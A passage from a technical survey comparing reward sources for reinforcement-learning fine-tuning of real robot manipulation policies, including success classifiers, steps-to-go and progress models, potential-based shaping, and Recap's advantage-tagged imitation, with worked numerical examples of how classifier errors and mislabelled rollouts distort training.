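An operator watches the robot throughout training and can take over with the SpaceMouse. HIL-SERL stores these corrections with 20 to 30 initial demonstrations, and draws half of every training batch from this store and half from the robot's recent experience. The operator intervenes often at first and hardly at all by the end. Luo and colleagues advise against long takeovers that finish the task, because these inflate the Q-function's predictions early in training.

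The table shows some of the results, from 100 trials per task. The imitation baseline is HG-DAgger, in which a person also takes over when the policy goes wrong, but the policy learns by copying the corrections. For Jenga, the baseline instead copied 50 demonstrations.

| Task | Classifier accuracy | Training time | Success with imitation | Success with HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 97% | 1.5 h | 29% | 100% |
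| Mount a car dashboard part | 98% | 2 h | 41% | 100% |
| Hand over an object between arms | 99% | 2.5 h | 79% | 100% |
| Fit a timing belt | 96% | 6 h | 2% | 100% |
| Whip a block out of a Jenga tower | (human verdict) | 1.25 h | 8% | 100% |

The policies for all the other tasks also reached 100% success, after 1 to 2.5 hours of training. The average time to complete a task was 5.4 seconds, compared with 9.6 seconds for imitation. Luo and colleagues ran the motherboard policies one after another, with scripted movements in between, and the computer then booted. This is good evidence that the classifiers had rewarded real insertions, because it doesn't depend on anyone interpreting a camera image.

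Success also depended on demonstrations and corrections, not just the classifier. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections during training, the success rate was 48% for the memory card, 0% for the dashboard and 100% for flipping an object in a pan. With neither demonstrations nor corrections, it was 0% on all three tasks. The test conditions were also close to those in training, with starting positions varying by at most a few centimetres on nearly every task.

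### ConRFT: from imitation to Q-learning

*ConRFT* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of reward to Octo-small, an openly available VLA policy. For each task, operators first record successful and unsuccessful examples to train a binary classifier, and collect 20 to 30 demonstrations for the policy. Training then keeps the layers that process images and language fixed and changes only the action head, the part of the network that produces movements. The new action head is a consistency policy, a faster relative of a diffusion model.

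Training minimizes the same two-part loss throughout:

$$\mathcal{L} = \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}} + \eta\,\mathcal{L}_{Q}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{Q} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s,a)\big]$$

The first term measures the distance between the policy's actions and the recorded ones. The second is lower when the policy picks actions with high Q-values. In the offline stage, which uses only the demonstrations, $\beta$ is 1.0 and $\eta$ is 0.1, so imitation dominates. Once the robot starts to practise, $\beta$ drops to 0.5 and $\eta$ rises to 1.0. This increases the weight of the Q-term relative to imitation twentyfold, although the term's effect also depends on the size of the rewards.

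With so few demonstrations, the Q-function's predictions are unreliable for actions that no operator tried. In the offline stage, ConRFT therefore lowers those predictions when they exceed a reference value. Without the imitation term, this stage produced policies that failed every task. With both the imitation term and the Q-term, the average success rate was 39.4%, the same as with imitation alone. But the Q-term reduced the human help needed once practice started, on two tasks where Chen and colleagues compared policies that had begun with both terms and with imitation alone.

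Chen and colleagues keep the imitation term during practice to prevent sudden, possibly unsafe changes in behaviour. As in HIL-SERL, a person can take over, and their corrections are added to the demonstrations. Half of each batch comes from this combined set and half from the robot's own experience. In the paper's formula, the imitation term applies to both halves, so the policy is also trained to imitate its own earlier actions, including those from failed rollouts.

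The reward is +10 when the classifier predicts success and −0.05 for every step. Before discounting, a rollout that succeeds after 30 steps earns 8.5, one that succeeds after 60 earns 7, and one that ends in failure after 100 steps earns −5. A false positive after 10 steps would earn 9.5, more than a slower real success.

ConRFT raised average success from 39.4% to 96.3% on eight real-arm tasks, from putting a spoon on a cloth to hanging a decorative knot on a hook, with 15 to 90 minutes of practice per task. Successful attempts also became shorter, falling from an average of 57.5 steps to 30.7. With the same number of practice episodes, HG-DAgger reached 65% and HIL-SERL, which starts without a pretrained policy, reached 31.9%. Chen and colleagues note that HIL-SERL usually needs more than two hours, so that comparison mostly shows how much time the VLA policy's earlier training saves.

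Even after imitating 150 human demonstrations, Octo averaged 58.3% success on three of the tasks, while ConRFT averaged 93.3% with 20 demonstrations and 80 to 120 practice rollouts. ConRFT also worked with two larger VLA policies, raising success from a little over 50% to 100% on three tasks. All these figures come from 20 trials per task. A result of 20 successes in 20 trials is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%, compared with about 3% for HIL-SERL's 100 successes in 100 trials.

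### USER: a rule, a person or a classifier

*USER* is an openly available software system for training policies on real robots, and it lets designers choose where the reward comes from. Zang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *USER*, used a different source depending on the task:

| Source of reward | Basis of the verdict | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Distance between the gripper's position and a fixed target | Inserting a peg, plugging in a charger |
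| Person | An operator's judgment of success or failure | Tightening a cap, moving an object between trays |
| ResNet-18 classifier | Camera images | Inserting a peg |

The rule is a success predicate that works outside a simulator, because the robot can calculate its gripper's position accurately from its joints, and the hole and the socket stay where they are. No camera has to locate anything. With this reward, small policies learned both tasks almost perfectly in about 2,000 seconds. But the rule checks the gripper's position, not the peg's, so if the peg slipped upwards between the fingers, the gripper could reach its target while the peg was still outside the hole.

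Having a person judge success avoids this problem and needs no preparation, but someone has to watch every rollout. For the cap, the operator presses a foot pedal to signal success. In Luo and colleagues' Jenga task, a person likewise labelled each attempt at the end.

To train the classifier, operators recorded 20 successful attempts and held the robot still for 20 steps at the end of each to gather enough positive images. The dataset has about 1,600 images, with roughly three failures for every success. On peg insertion, a small policy trained with this classifier did about as well as one trained with a person judging success. The result is encouraging for training without a human judge, but it covers one task with a fixed hole, and Zang and colleagues do not plot the rule in the same comparison.

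They also report results for π0, a VLA policy from Physical Intelligence. Its successes at moving an object between trays rose from 39 to 58 in 60 trials, and at clearing a table from 9 to 16 in 20. These gains came from HG-DAgger, not from any of the three rewards. Operators took over whenever necessary to make every episode succeed, and π0 learned to imitate their corrections. The operators' judgment of success affected the weights only through when they took over and what they did. Recap, the method behind π\*0.6, also uses human takeovers but combines them with success labels.

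### States missing from the labelled images

The USER classifier's dataset shows a weakness of this kind of reward, because it may contain no failed attempts. Of its 1,600 images, 400 are positives, with 20 still images from each of 20 attempts. The other 1,200 apparently show the peg approaching the hole in attempts that later succeeded. If so, the classifier was trained to distinguish an inserted peg from one approaching the hole, but not from one jammed against the rim or dropped beside the hole.

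A policy that learns by trial and error will reach such states. If the classifier accepts a jammed peg as a success, the reward reinforces the failure, as with the bowl behind the plate's rim, and jammed pegs make up a growing share of the policy's experience. The classifier's error rate then rises on the images it receives, even though it hasn't changed on the original images. Testing on held-out images from the operator's recordings would not reveal this, because they have the same gap as the training images. Wan and colleagues make the general point that the credibility of a learned verdict depends on how well the network generalizes beyond its training and validation data.

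Chen and colleagues describe this danger in their own system, where the robot might move its gripper to a particular spot that triggers a false positive, and training could then settle on that behaviour. They report no measured case. HIL-SERL's results suggest that careful designers can avoid this problem, at least in a small workspace.

Several features of these systems help keep the policy near the labelled images. The demonstrations steer it towards the intended method, and designers crop the images and restrict the robot's movements. For the charger, Zang and colleagues confined the gripper to a region a few centimetres across. A person who notices the robot exploiting the classifier can also take over, but the earlier steps stay in the stored experience with their false rewards unless someone relabels or removes them.

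### Adding fresh negatives

An older remedy is to keep training the classifier as the policy changes. VICE (variational inverse control with events), a 2018 method, does this, and Luo and colleagues cite it among earlier work on success classifiers. The designers supply examples of success, and the states the policy visits serve as negatives. If the policy starts to jam the peg, images of jammed pegs soon enter the negative set, and the classifier learns to reject them.

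With equal numbers of positives and negatives, an ideal classifier of this kind would output

$$D(s) = \frac{p_{\text{success}}(s)}{p_{\text{success}}(s) + p_{\text{policy}}(s)}$$

where $p_{\text{success}}(s)$ is how common state $s$ is among the success examples and $p_{\text{policy}}(s)$ how common it is among the policy's own states. A jammed peg never occurs in the success examples, so once the policy has jammed one, the ideal output is 0. Before that, both terms are 0 and the formula doesn't determine the output at all, which is the gap that a fixed classifier leaves open.

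However, VICE also labels the policy's real successes as negatives, so the reward for doing the task correctly can shrink as the policy improves. For an inserted peg, the classifier outputs 0.5 when that state is equally common among the success examples and the policy's states, and 0.2 when it is four times as common among the policy's states.

Later work reduces this problem by asking a person to check states that the classifier scores as likely successes. Confirmed successes become positive training examples, and false positives become negative ones. In the earlier example of 2,000 bowl rollouts, checking only the 185 accepted ones would expose every false positive, though it would miss the 10 rejected successes.

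HIL-SERL, ConRFT and USER all train the classifier before reinforcement learning starts. For some HIL-SERL tasks, Luo and colleagues also record examples that the classifier gets wrong, or that they expect it to get wrong, and add them to the training set, which is a manual version of the older remedy. ConRFT and USER describe only the initial collection. Training the classifier beforehand is simpler than retraining it alongside the policy and keeps the reward stable, but the designers have to anticipate the states that mislead the classifier or notice them in time.

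Each new task needs a new set of images and a new classifier. This takes five minutes, which is manageable for a factory but a lot for a household robot. Like a simulator's success check, the classifier does not reward partial success, and *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) notes that learning from such rewards is often slow.

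## Steps-to-go and progress models as reward and success detector

Each step of a demonstration can be labeled automatically with the number of steps left until the task is complete. For example, if an operator took 80 steps to put a bowl on a plate, the label at step 50 is 30. A network trained to predict this number from camera images can supply a reward at every step, because the number should fall as the robot gets closer to finishing. It can also detect success, because the number should be near zero at the end. One such network can cover every task in the demonstrations, whereas HIL-SERL and ConRFT need a new classifier for each task.

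### Predicting the steps to go

Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, start from PaLI, a VLM with 3 billion parameters, and train it on demonstrations with two objectives. One is ordinary imitation. For the other, the network receives an observation $o_t$ and a goal $g$ that the demonstrator reached at some later step $t'$, and learns to predict the number of steps in between:

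$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{steps-to-go}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(t'-t \mid o_t, g)\big]$$

The network outputs a probability for each possible number of remaining steps, and the average of this distribution is the estimate $d(o,g)$. If a peg might be slipping out of the gripper, the network may put half the probability on 4 steps and half on 20, which gives $d = 12$.

After this stage, one copy of the network becomes the policy and practises. Another copy stays frozen and provides both the reward and the success label:

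$$r_t = d(o_t,g) - d(o_{t+1},g), \qquad \text{success}(o,g) = 1 \ \text{ if } \ d(o,g)\le s$$

The threshold $s$ is a very small number of steps. Ghasemipour and colleagues found this detector much more reliable than one trained to answer yes or no. An episode ends when the detector detects success, time runs out, or an operator stops it. Without the detector, much of the data would show the robot idle after it had finished.

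The policy update is a simple policy gradient called REINFORCE. It has no value function and multiplies each action's gradient by the discounted sum of the rewards that follow, with a discount factor of 0.9. Suppose the robot is lowering the bowl, drops it and picks it up again, and that $s = 1$:

| Event | Predicted steps to go | Reward | Discounted return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowering the bowl | 6 → 5 | +1 | 2.86 |
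| Lowering the bowl | 5 → 4 | +1 | 2.07 |
| The bowl slips | 4 → 9 | −5 | 1.19 |
| Recovery | 9 → 7 | +2 | 6.88 |
| Recovery | 7 → 5 | +2 | 5.42 |
| Recovery | 5 → 3 | +2 | 3.80 |
| Bowl on the plate | 3 → 1 | +2 | 2.00 |

A reward of +1 means the robot is progressing at the demonstrators' speed, and +2 means twice that speed. The slip subtracts 5 from the return, but the recovery brings the return back above zero, so training on this rollout makes the slip slightly more probable. A rollout that kept hold of the bowl and finished in three more steps would have had a return of 2.71 at the same point, so over many rollouts training favors the firm grip.

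### Results on simulated and real robots

Most of the experiments use LanguageTable, in which an arm pushes coloured blocks around a table on instructions such as "move the blue moon to the red pentagon". With 10% of the simulated demonstrations, imitation alone succeeded 45% of the time. Adding practice raised this to 75% and increased robot time by 10%. Imitation alone reached only 60% even with eight times as many demonstrations. Ghasemipour and colleagues also describe the added practice as 1% more episodes, probably measuring the same run against the full dataset instead of the 10% subset.

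On real robots, practice raised success from about 62% to about 87%, whether the first stage had used 20% or 80% of the demonstrations. The extra episodes equaled about 3% of the relevant episodes in the full dataset, so the run that started from 20% added about 15% to its data. Each experiment took around 20 hours on three or four robots. One person watched all the robots, put back blocks that had fallen off the table and reshuffled the blocks every few minutes, but gave no success labels.

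In another test the robots had to push a toy banana, though the demonstrations contained only blocks. A banana spins when the arm pushes it in the wrong place. After about eight hours of fine-tuning on two robots, success rose from 63% to 85%, and the policy learned to push at the middle or the tips.

The pretraining of the reward network mattered a great deal. Ghasemipour and colleagues kept the same starting policy and changed only the network that supplied the reward. With a network trained on the robot data alone, practice gave hardly any improvement at 10% or 20% of the demonstrations. A network whose vision and language parts had been pretrained separately but never together gave better results, though still well below those with PaLI.

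The third test was a simulated task in which two arms insert a peg into a socket. Training on 5,000 recorded episodes plus 2,500 practice episodes gave a better policy than training on 10,000 recorded episodes. The recordings all ended in success but left time for mistakes and recoveries, which may explain why the predicted steps-to-go rose, as it should, when the peg fell and stayed high after a grasp at a bad angle. None of the cameras could show whether the peg had reached the bottom of the socket, so Ghasemipour and colleagues added a small bonus when the simulator's success condition held. On a real robot, they would have needed another sensor or a person to check this.

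### Why going back and forth earns nothing

Without discounting, the sum of the rewards over a rollout is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[d(o_t)-d(o_{t+1})\big] = d(o_0)-d(o_T)$$

Every prediction except the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels and the sum telescopes. If the robot carries the bowl towards the plate and back, it gains 5 on the way there and loses 5 on the way back.

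For the same reason, most prediction errors cancel out. If the network predicts too few remaining steps halfway through, the robot receives too much reward on entering that state and loses the excess on leaving it. An error in the last prediction is never canceled. Suppose the network predicts 30 steps at the start and 1 when the bowl is lying just behind the plate's rim. This failed episode receives a total reward of 29, the same as a real success with a final prediction of 1, and the detector ends the episode before a later prediction can correct the error.

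With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9, the cancellation is only approximate. Moving 5 steps closer and then straight back earns $5 - 0.9\times 5 = 0.5$. Repeating this forever would earn about 2.6, less than the 5 for moving closer once and staying there. Going back and forth is therefore not worthwhile, although the policy may still benefit from staying where it is.

### When shaping leaves the best policy unchanged

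Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, object to rewards of this form because they can make a policy prefer a safe, nearly finished state to a risky attempt at finishing. Let $\Phi$ be a model's estimate of progress, from 0 at the start to 1 at the goal, and let the reward be the change in $\Phi$. The robot holds a peg above its hole, where $\Phi = 0.9$. Trying to insert it works 60% of the time. Otherwise the peg rolls out of reach and $\Phi$ drops to 0.3. Ignoring the discount for this one step, the attempt earns on average

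$$0.6\times(+0.1) + 0.4\times(-0.6) = -0.18$$

and waiting earns 0, so the best policy is to wait. With a success label as the only reward, the attempt would be worth 0.6 and waiting still 0.

Potential-based shaping, which STARE-VLA also uses, avoids this problem. The designer keeps the success reward and adds a term with the discount factor inside it:

$$r = r_{\text{success}} + \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

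The discounted sum of the added terms telescopes exactly:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The first term on the right vanishes if the episode continues indefinitely or if the designer sets $\Phi$ to zero when it ends. That leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$, which the policy cannot influence, so the ranking of policies does not change. In the example, the attempt is now worth $0.6 - 0.9 = -0.3$ and waiting forever is worth $-0.9$. The difference is 0.6, the same as with the success label alone.

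The result, which Ghasemipour and colleagues trace to a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell, requires that $\Phi$ depend only on the state and stay fixed during training, and that the shaping term use the same $\gamma$ as the return. $\Phi$ does not have to be correct. If the model gives the bowl behind the rim a progress value of 0.97, the robot still gains nothing overall by leaving it there. A wrong $\Phi$ can slow learning by pointing the robot in the wrong direction, but it does not change which policy is best.

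A wrong prediction in $r_{\text{success}}$ does change the best policy. Robo-Dopamine sets this reward automatically, giving 1 when the model's estimate reaches 0.95, so nobody has to watch the robot. The bowl behind the rim, with an estimate of 0.97, would count as a success. Shaping then preserves the best policy for an objective that rewards this failure.

The steps-to-go reward has no separate success term at all. Ghasemipour and colleagues rewrite it, with $V = -d$, as

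$$r_t = (1-\gamma)\,V(o_{t+1}) + \big[\gamma V(o_{t+1}) - V(o_t)\big]$$

The bracketed expression is a shaping term. The remaining term is a penalty at every step, equal to a tenth of the predicted steps to go when $\gamma = 0.9$. The objective therefore depends entirely on predictions, and a persistent error in them can change the best policy. In addition, $d$ estimates how many steps the demonstrators would need from a given state, which may be far fewer than the robot needs.

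Robo-Dopamine's experiments support the argument about waiting. On three real-robot tasks, success averaged 85.0% with the full method and 41.3% without the shaping formula. Policies trained without the formula stopped in states that were merely good enough. Tan, Chen and colleagues trained the progress model, a VLM, on more than 3,400 hours of robot and human video, then adapted it to each task with one demonstration. Without this adaptation, success fell to 63.2% because the model sometimes rewarded poor actions and penalized good ones.

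The dense reward helped much more on real robots than in simulation. Across eight real tasks, the full method averaged 95.2%, compared with 68.0% for ConRFT with only a success reward. In simulation, the figures were 81.0% and 79.9%, although the dense reward needed about 30% fewer rollouts to approach that level.

### VLAC: comparing two images

VLAC is a VLM that compares two images from an attempt and outputs a change in progress, positive if the second image is closer to the goal and negative if it is further away. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, take the labels from the timing of successful recordings. For images at steps $i$ and $i+\Delta t$ of a recording with $T$ steps, the label is

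$$c_{i,\,i+\Delta t} = \frac{\Delta t}{T-i}$$

In a recording of 100 steps, going from step 40 to step 55 covers 15 of the remaining 60 steps, so the label is 25%. Going from step 80 to step 95 also takes 15 steps, but the label is 75% because only 20 steps remained.

VLAC also predicts whether the task is done. For training, Zhai and colleagues label the first 80% of each recording "no" and the last 5% "yes", and leave the rest unlabelled because they can't tell exactly when the task was completed. The labels therefore depend on position in the recording, and nobody checks the state of the objects.

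The training data include over 3,000 hours of human video, about 1,200 hours of public robot recordings and at least 15 hours from the team's own robots. All the recordings used to teach progress show successful attempts. To teach the model about failure, Zhai and colleagues reverse pairs of images, label nearly identical images as no progress, and sometimes attach an instruction from a different recording and label the result as no progress too. Reversing a recording of a bowl being put on a plate gives an example of the bowl moving away from the plate, but not of the bowl landing next to it.

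Even so, the model detected many failures. Zhai and colleagues tested it on videos of successful and failed attempts from a dataset it was not trained on, giving it one example video of the task. They measured how well its estimates followed the order of the images, both forwards and backwards, with 1 being perfect. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 0.89 on the successes and 0.44 on the failures.

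This measures how well the model tracks progress through a whole video, not how well it judges the final outcome. A smaller version, the 2-billion-parameter VLAC, judged outcomes poorly in a test by Tan, Chen and colleagues. They collected 180 real rollouts of stacking blocks, folding a shirt and clearing a desk, split equally among successes, partial successes and failures. VLAC classified 33.9% correctly, while their own model classified 92.8% correctly with several cameras and 83.9% with one. They attribute much of the difference to hidden objects, since a hand can cover the block it is stacking. The test comes from a competing team and did not include the larger VLAC.

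That larger version supplied the reward and the done signal in Zhai and colleagues' robot experiments. The policy was a 2-billion-parameter VLAC, trained first by imitation on about 100 demonstrations and then with PPO. The four tasks were sweeping rubbish into a bin, putting a bowl on a plate, unfolding a mat and moving rice into a cooker. The success rate rose from about 30% to about 90% within 200 episodes.

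People helped in three ways, which Zhai and colleagues tested separately:

| Help during practice | Final success, averaged over four tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 88% |
| Restart the robot in positions where it often fails | 90% |
| Demonstrate the task when the robot cannot find a way | 98% |
| Replay demonstrations collected before practice | 93% |

The paper gives the second average as 95%, which does not match its results for the individual tasks. Each result comes from only ten trials per task, and on the rice task the policy scored 100% without help but 70% and 80% with two of the three kinds of help. The effect on speed is more convincing, as Zhai and colleagues report about 50% better sample efficiency with help. They also found that help is needed because, even with a reward for progress, the policy deteriorated quickly and was almost impossible to recover if the robot went without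 a success for a while.

Unlike the reward, demonstrations also give the policy human judgment that doesn't depend on VLAC's estimate of progress, because the policy learns to imitate them directly.

### RARM: no reward without a confident match

A progress model outputs an estimate even for a state unlike any in its training data. As an optional check, Robo-Dopamine estimates progress twice, once by comparison with the start and once by comparison with the goal, and gives the result less weight when the two estimates disagree. *RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds its whole reward around such a check.

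RARM needs one successful demonstration per task. It cuts the demonstration into overlapping five-frame clips and gives each a progress value from 0 to 1 based on its position. During practice, a network that Yang and colleagues trained on ordinary videos compares the robot's latest five frames with every clip and picks the best match. The robot receives a reward of 1 if the match is strong enough and its progress value is higher than any confirmed so far, and 0 otherwise. RARM sets the required match strength for each clip by comparing the demonstration with itself.

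Going back and forth earns nothing here either, because revisiting a state sets no new record. But this reward is not potential-based shaping, so it can favour one successful method over another. A jump from 20% to 60% earns 1, the same as an advance from 20% to 22%, so a policy that passes through the demonstration's stages in small steps earns more than one that takes a shortcut. As with STARE-VLA's stages, a robot that pushes a can the demonstrator lifted might earn very little.

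Yang and colleagues tested the reward on π0. They used DSRL, a method that learns to choose the random noise from which π0 generates its movements. The comparison was with a sparse reward that only marks success or failure. The table shows successes in 30 trials:

| Task | π0 alone | Sparse reward, 30 practice rollouts | RARM, 30 practice rollouts | Sparse reward, 90 practice rollouts | RARM, 90 practice rollouts |
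|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 10 | 16 | 19 | 23 | 29 |
| Pick an eraser out of a box | 5 | 9 | 17 | 20 | 25 |
| Hand an object from arm to arm | 2 | 5 | 14 | 14 | 23 |
| Fold clothes | 2 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 25 |

The gap is widest for folding. A complete fold has three stages and almost never happened by chance, so the sparse reward gave the algorithm little to learn from, while RARM rewarded partial folds. Still, neither reward had helped much after 30 rollouts. A dense reward is also not always better than a sparse one. With Robometer, a general-purpose reward model, the hand-over succeeded only 5 times in 30 after 90 practice rollouts, compared with 14 times in 30 with the sparse reward.

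Yang and colleagues also compared the rewards for one successful and one failed attempt at folding. Under the same rule of rewarding only new records, the failed attempt received 82% to 97% of the successful one's reward with four other progress models, and 50% with RARM. Without the confidence test, RARM gave the failure about 1.9 times as much reward as the success. This is a single pair of rollouts, but it suggests that a reward for resembling a demonstration can be badly wrong when the model also has to score poor matches.

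### Looking like a demonstration near its end

All these models learn progress from when each frame occurs in a demonstration. The people who recorded and trimmed the demonstrations defined success by choosing where to end them, and the network must learn from images what the final frames have in common. For "put the bowl on the plate", the bowl is on the plate in all of these frames, but often the gripper is also open and the arm is moving away. If these signs always occur together, the demonstrations provide no basis for treating the bowl's position, rather than the other two, as the sign of success.

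The policy is therefore rewarded more for looking like a demonstration near its end than for putting the bowl on the plate. It may earn this reward even if it drops the bowl behind the rim, opens its gripper and withdraws the arm. Adding wrist cameras can help when the failure is visible from another angle, but not when the outcome depends on something no camera shows, such as the depth of the peg. Yang and colleagues list grip stability, contact forces and slight deformation among the details that RARM may miss. RARM's confidence test doesn't solve this problem, because a failure that looks like success also matches the demonstration well.

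In the steps-to-go experiments, Ghasemipour and colleagues report that success rates can peak and then fall as practice continues, which they attribute to over-optimization of the reward. The policy may have begun to exploit errors in the predictions, but an unstable training algorithm could also cause the decline. Recording the predicted steps to go at the end of each rollout, along with a person's judgment of whether it succeeded, would help separate the two explanations. If the predicted steps to go kept falling while the person saw more failures, the policy would be exploiting the reward.

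Ghasemipour and colleagues also suggest labelling rollouts from robot policies and training the steps-to-go model on them. The training data would then include robot failures, such as bowls behind the rim. Recap trains its value function in roughly this way, on successful and failed rollouts that people have labelled.

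## How Recap trains π*0.6 from success labels

For each rollout, Recap needs one human judgment of whether the robot did the task. Amin and colleagues train a value function on these judgments and use its predictions to mark each short stretch of movement as better or worse than expected. The policy learns to imitate all of the movements with their marks included in the prompt, and at run time the prompt always contains the "better" mark. The name stands for "RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies", where RL is reinforcement learning. The Physical Intelligence team described the method in a 2025 preprint and revised the description for a robotics conference in July 2026, changing a few details.

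### A price for time and a price for failure

For a rollout that ends at step $T$, Amin and colleagues define the reward as

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } t = T \text{ and the rollout succeeded}\\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{if } t = T \text{ and the rollout failed}\\ -1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

At step $t$, the rewards still to come therefore add up to

$$R_t = -(T-t) \ \text{ in a success}, \qquad R_t = -(T-t) - C_{\text{fail}} \ \text{ in a failure}$$

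The robots in these experiments receive 50 commands per second, so an attempt that folds a shirt in 100 seconds has a return of −5,000 from the first step. If $C_{\text{fail}}$ were only 3,000, an attempt that failed after ten seconds would have a return of −3,500, which is higher than the return for folding the shirt. $C_{\text{fail}}$ has to be large enough to prevent this, but Amin and colleagues say only that it is large.

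In the conference version, Amin and colleagues explain the −1 as a time penalty that encourages the robot to work quickly. In the preprint, they instead choose the reward so that the value function predicts minus the number of steps left until success. This is the steps-to-go prediction of Ghasemipour and colleagues with the sign reversed, but it also covers failures, so an image of a bowl behind the plate's rim can have a target of $-C_{\text{fail}}$ in Recap's data.

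### Predicting the return

The value function has the same design as the policy but uses a smaller VLM, with 670 million parameters instead of 4 billion. It receives the same instruction as the policy. Amin and colleagues add some images and text from the web to its training data to prevent overfitting.

The network's output is a probability for each of 201 bins, which together cover the range of possible returns. For one observation, the loss is the cross-entropy

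$$-\log p_\phi(b_t \mid o_t, \ell)$$

where $b_t$ is the bin that contains the observed return $R_t$ and $\ell$ is the instruction. Suppose the robot holds a cup at an awkward angle, and 70% of the recorded rollouts that pass through this state succeed while 30% end with the cup on the floor. The loss is lowest when the network puts 70% of its probability on the returns of the successes and 30% on those of the failures. As in the steps-to-go model, the prediction is the average of this distribution:

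$$V(o_t,\ell) = \sum_{b} p_\phi(b \mid o_t,\ell)\, v(b)$$

where $v(b)$ is the return that bin $b$ stands for.

Tasks differ greatly in length, so Amin and colleagues scale each task's returns by the length of its longest episode, which puts the predictions between −1 and 0. This makes the bins fairly coarse. If the bins divide the range evenly and the longest T-shirt episode lasts 200 seconds, the time limit for that task, each bin would cover 50 steps, or one second. For box assembly, with a limit of 600 seconds, each would cover three seconds. The average over the bins can still reflect smaller differences, because probability can shift gradually between bins.

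The value function is trained on the observed returns of the rollouts, so it estimates the returns of the mixture of human operators and earlier policies that produced the data, rather than the best a robot could do. A Q-function like the one in HIL-SERL can in principle estimate the returns of a better policy than the one that collected the data. Amin and colleagues chose the simpler estimate because they found it highly reliable, and they leave the alternative to later work.

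### Ahead of schedule or behind it

During fine-tuning, the advantage compares predictions 50 steps apart, which is one second of robot time:

$$A_t = -50 + V(o_{t+50}) - V(o_t)$$

Suppose the value function predicts that 500 steps remain, so that $V(o_t) = -500$. One second later it predicts 430. The advantage is

$$-50 - 430 + 500 = +20$$

because the robot made 70 steps' worth of progress in 50 steps. If the later prediction is 470 instead, the advantage is $-50 - 470 + 500 = -20$. At 450, the robot would be exactly on schedule and the advantage would be 0. A robot that stands still for the whole second, with 500 steps still to go, gets −50. (These figures are in steps. On a task scaled by 10,000 steps, +20 becomes +0.002.)

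Mistakes that make failure more likely lower the value much more than delays do. If $C_{\text{fail}}$ is 10,000 steps, a mistake that raises the risk of failure from 5% to 10% lowers the value by about 500, as much as a ten-second delay.

Pre-training uses a longer window that runs to the end of the episode, so the advantage is the observed return minus the prediction, $R_t - V(o_t)$. If the value function predicted 500 more steps and the task took 460, the action at step $t$ gets an advantage of +40, even if the robot saved those 40 steps much later. This estimate is noisier, but it needs only one prediction per training example, so it can be computed while the policy trains. Amin and colleagues found that it works well with large amounts of data from many tasks.

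### A failure labelled as a success

Suppose a robot drops the bowl behind the plate's rim at the end of a 1,000-step rollout, and the person watching marks it as a success. With $C_{\text{fail}} = 1{,}000$, the correct value target is −1,500 at step 500 and −1,000 at the end. The wrong label changes these to −500 and 0. It raises every value target in the rollout by $C_{\text{fail}}$, including those for the first steps, when the robot had not yet done anything wrong.

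During pre-training, the wrong label also adds 1,000 directly to the advantage of every action in that rollout, so almost all of them will look better than expected. During fine-tuning, the label affects the advantages only through the value function, except in the last second of the rollout. The value function averages over similar rollouts, so one wrong label among fifty moves its prediction by about 20 steps.

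The harm is greater if people keep making the same mistake. For example, a policy might put the bowl on the plate half of the time and drop it behind the rim the other half. Once the bowl is above the plate, placing it properly takes 100 more steps and dropping it takes 80. The table shows the value at that moment and the advantages over the next 50 steps, again with $C_{\text{fail}} = 1{,}000$.

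| | Failures labelled correctly | Failures labelled as successes |
|---|---|---|
| Value with the bowl above the plate | −590 | −90 |
| Advantage of the placement on the plate | +490 | −10 |
| Advantage of the drop behind the rim | −490 | +10 |

The two outcomes are far apart when the labels are correct, but wrong labels make the drop score higher, even though it is a failure, because it takes 20 fewer steps and so incurs a smaller time penalty.

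The order reverses only if people miss almost all of these failures. If they recognise a share $s$ of them, the drop carries an average penalty of $1{,}000 \times s$, which exceeds the 20 steps saved as long as $s$ is above 2%. A large $C_{\text{fail}}$ therefore protects the policy against occasional slips of attention, but not against a kind of failure that people never notice, such as a box flap that looks locked but isn't.

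### Tags in the prompt

The advantage reaches the policy as a single bit. For each task, Amin and colleagues set a threshold $\epsilon_\ell$ and compute

$$I_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } A_t > \epsilon_\ell\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The policy's input contains the text "Advantage: positive" when $I_t = 1$ and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. Before moving, π\*0.6 generates a short description of its next subtask, such as picking up the coffee cup. The advantage text comes after this description and before the actions, so it affects how the robot moves but not which subtask it attempts.

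The training loss is the ordinary imitation loss, once without the tag and once with it:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t,\ell) \;-\; \alpha \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid I_t, o_t,\ell)\big]$$

In practice, Amin and colleagues randomly omit the tag from 30% of the training examples instead of tuning the weight $\alpha$. One network therefore learns to act both with and without the tag.

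The preprint's appendix defines the thresholds by the share of data that passes them. During pre-training, about 30% of each task's demonstration data count as positive, as estimated from a random sample of 10,000 data points. During fine-tuning, generally about 40% of the rollout data from each iteration count as positive. The main text of both versions instead sets the pre-training threshold at the 30th percentile of the *predicted values*. Taken literally, this would count nearly every action as positive, because it would compare an advantage, which is usually close to zero, with a value well below zero. The appendix is therefore probably more reliable on this point.

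### What the positive tag selects

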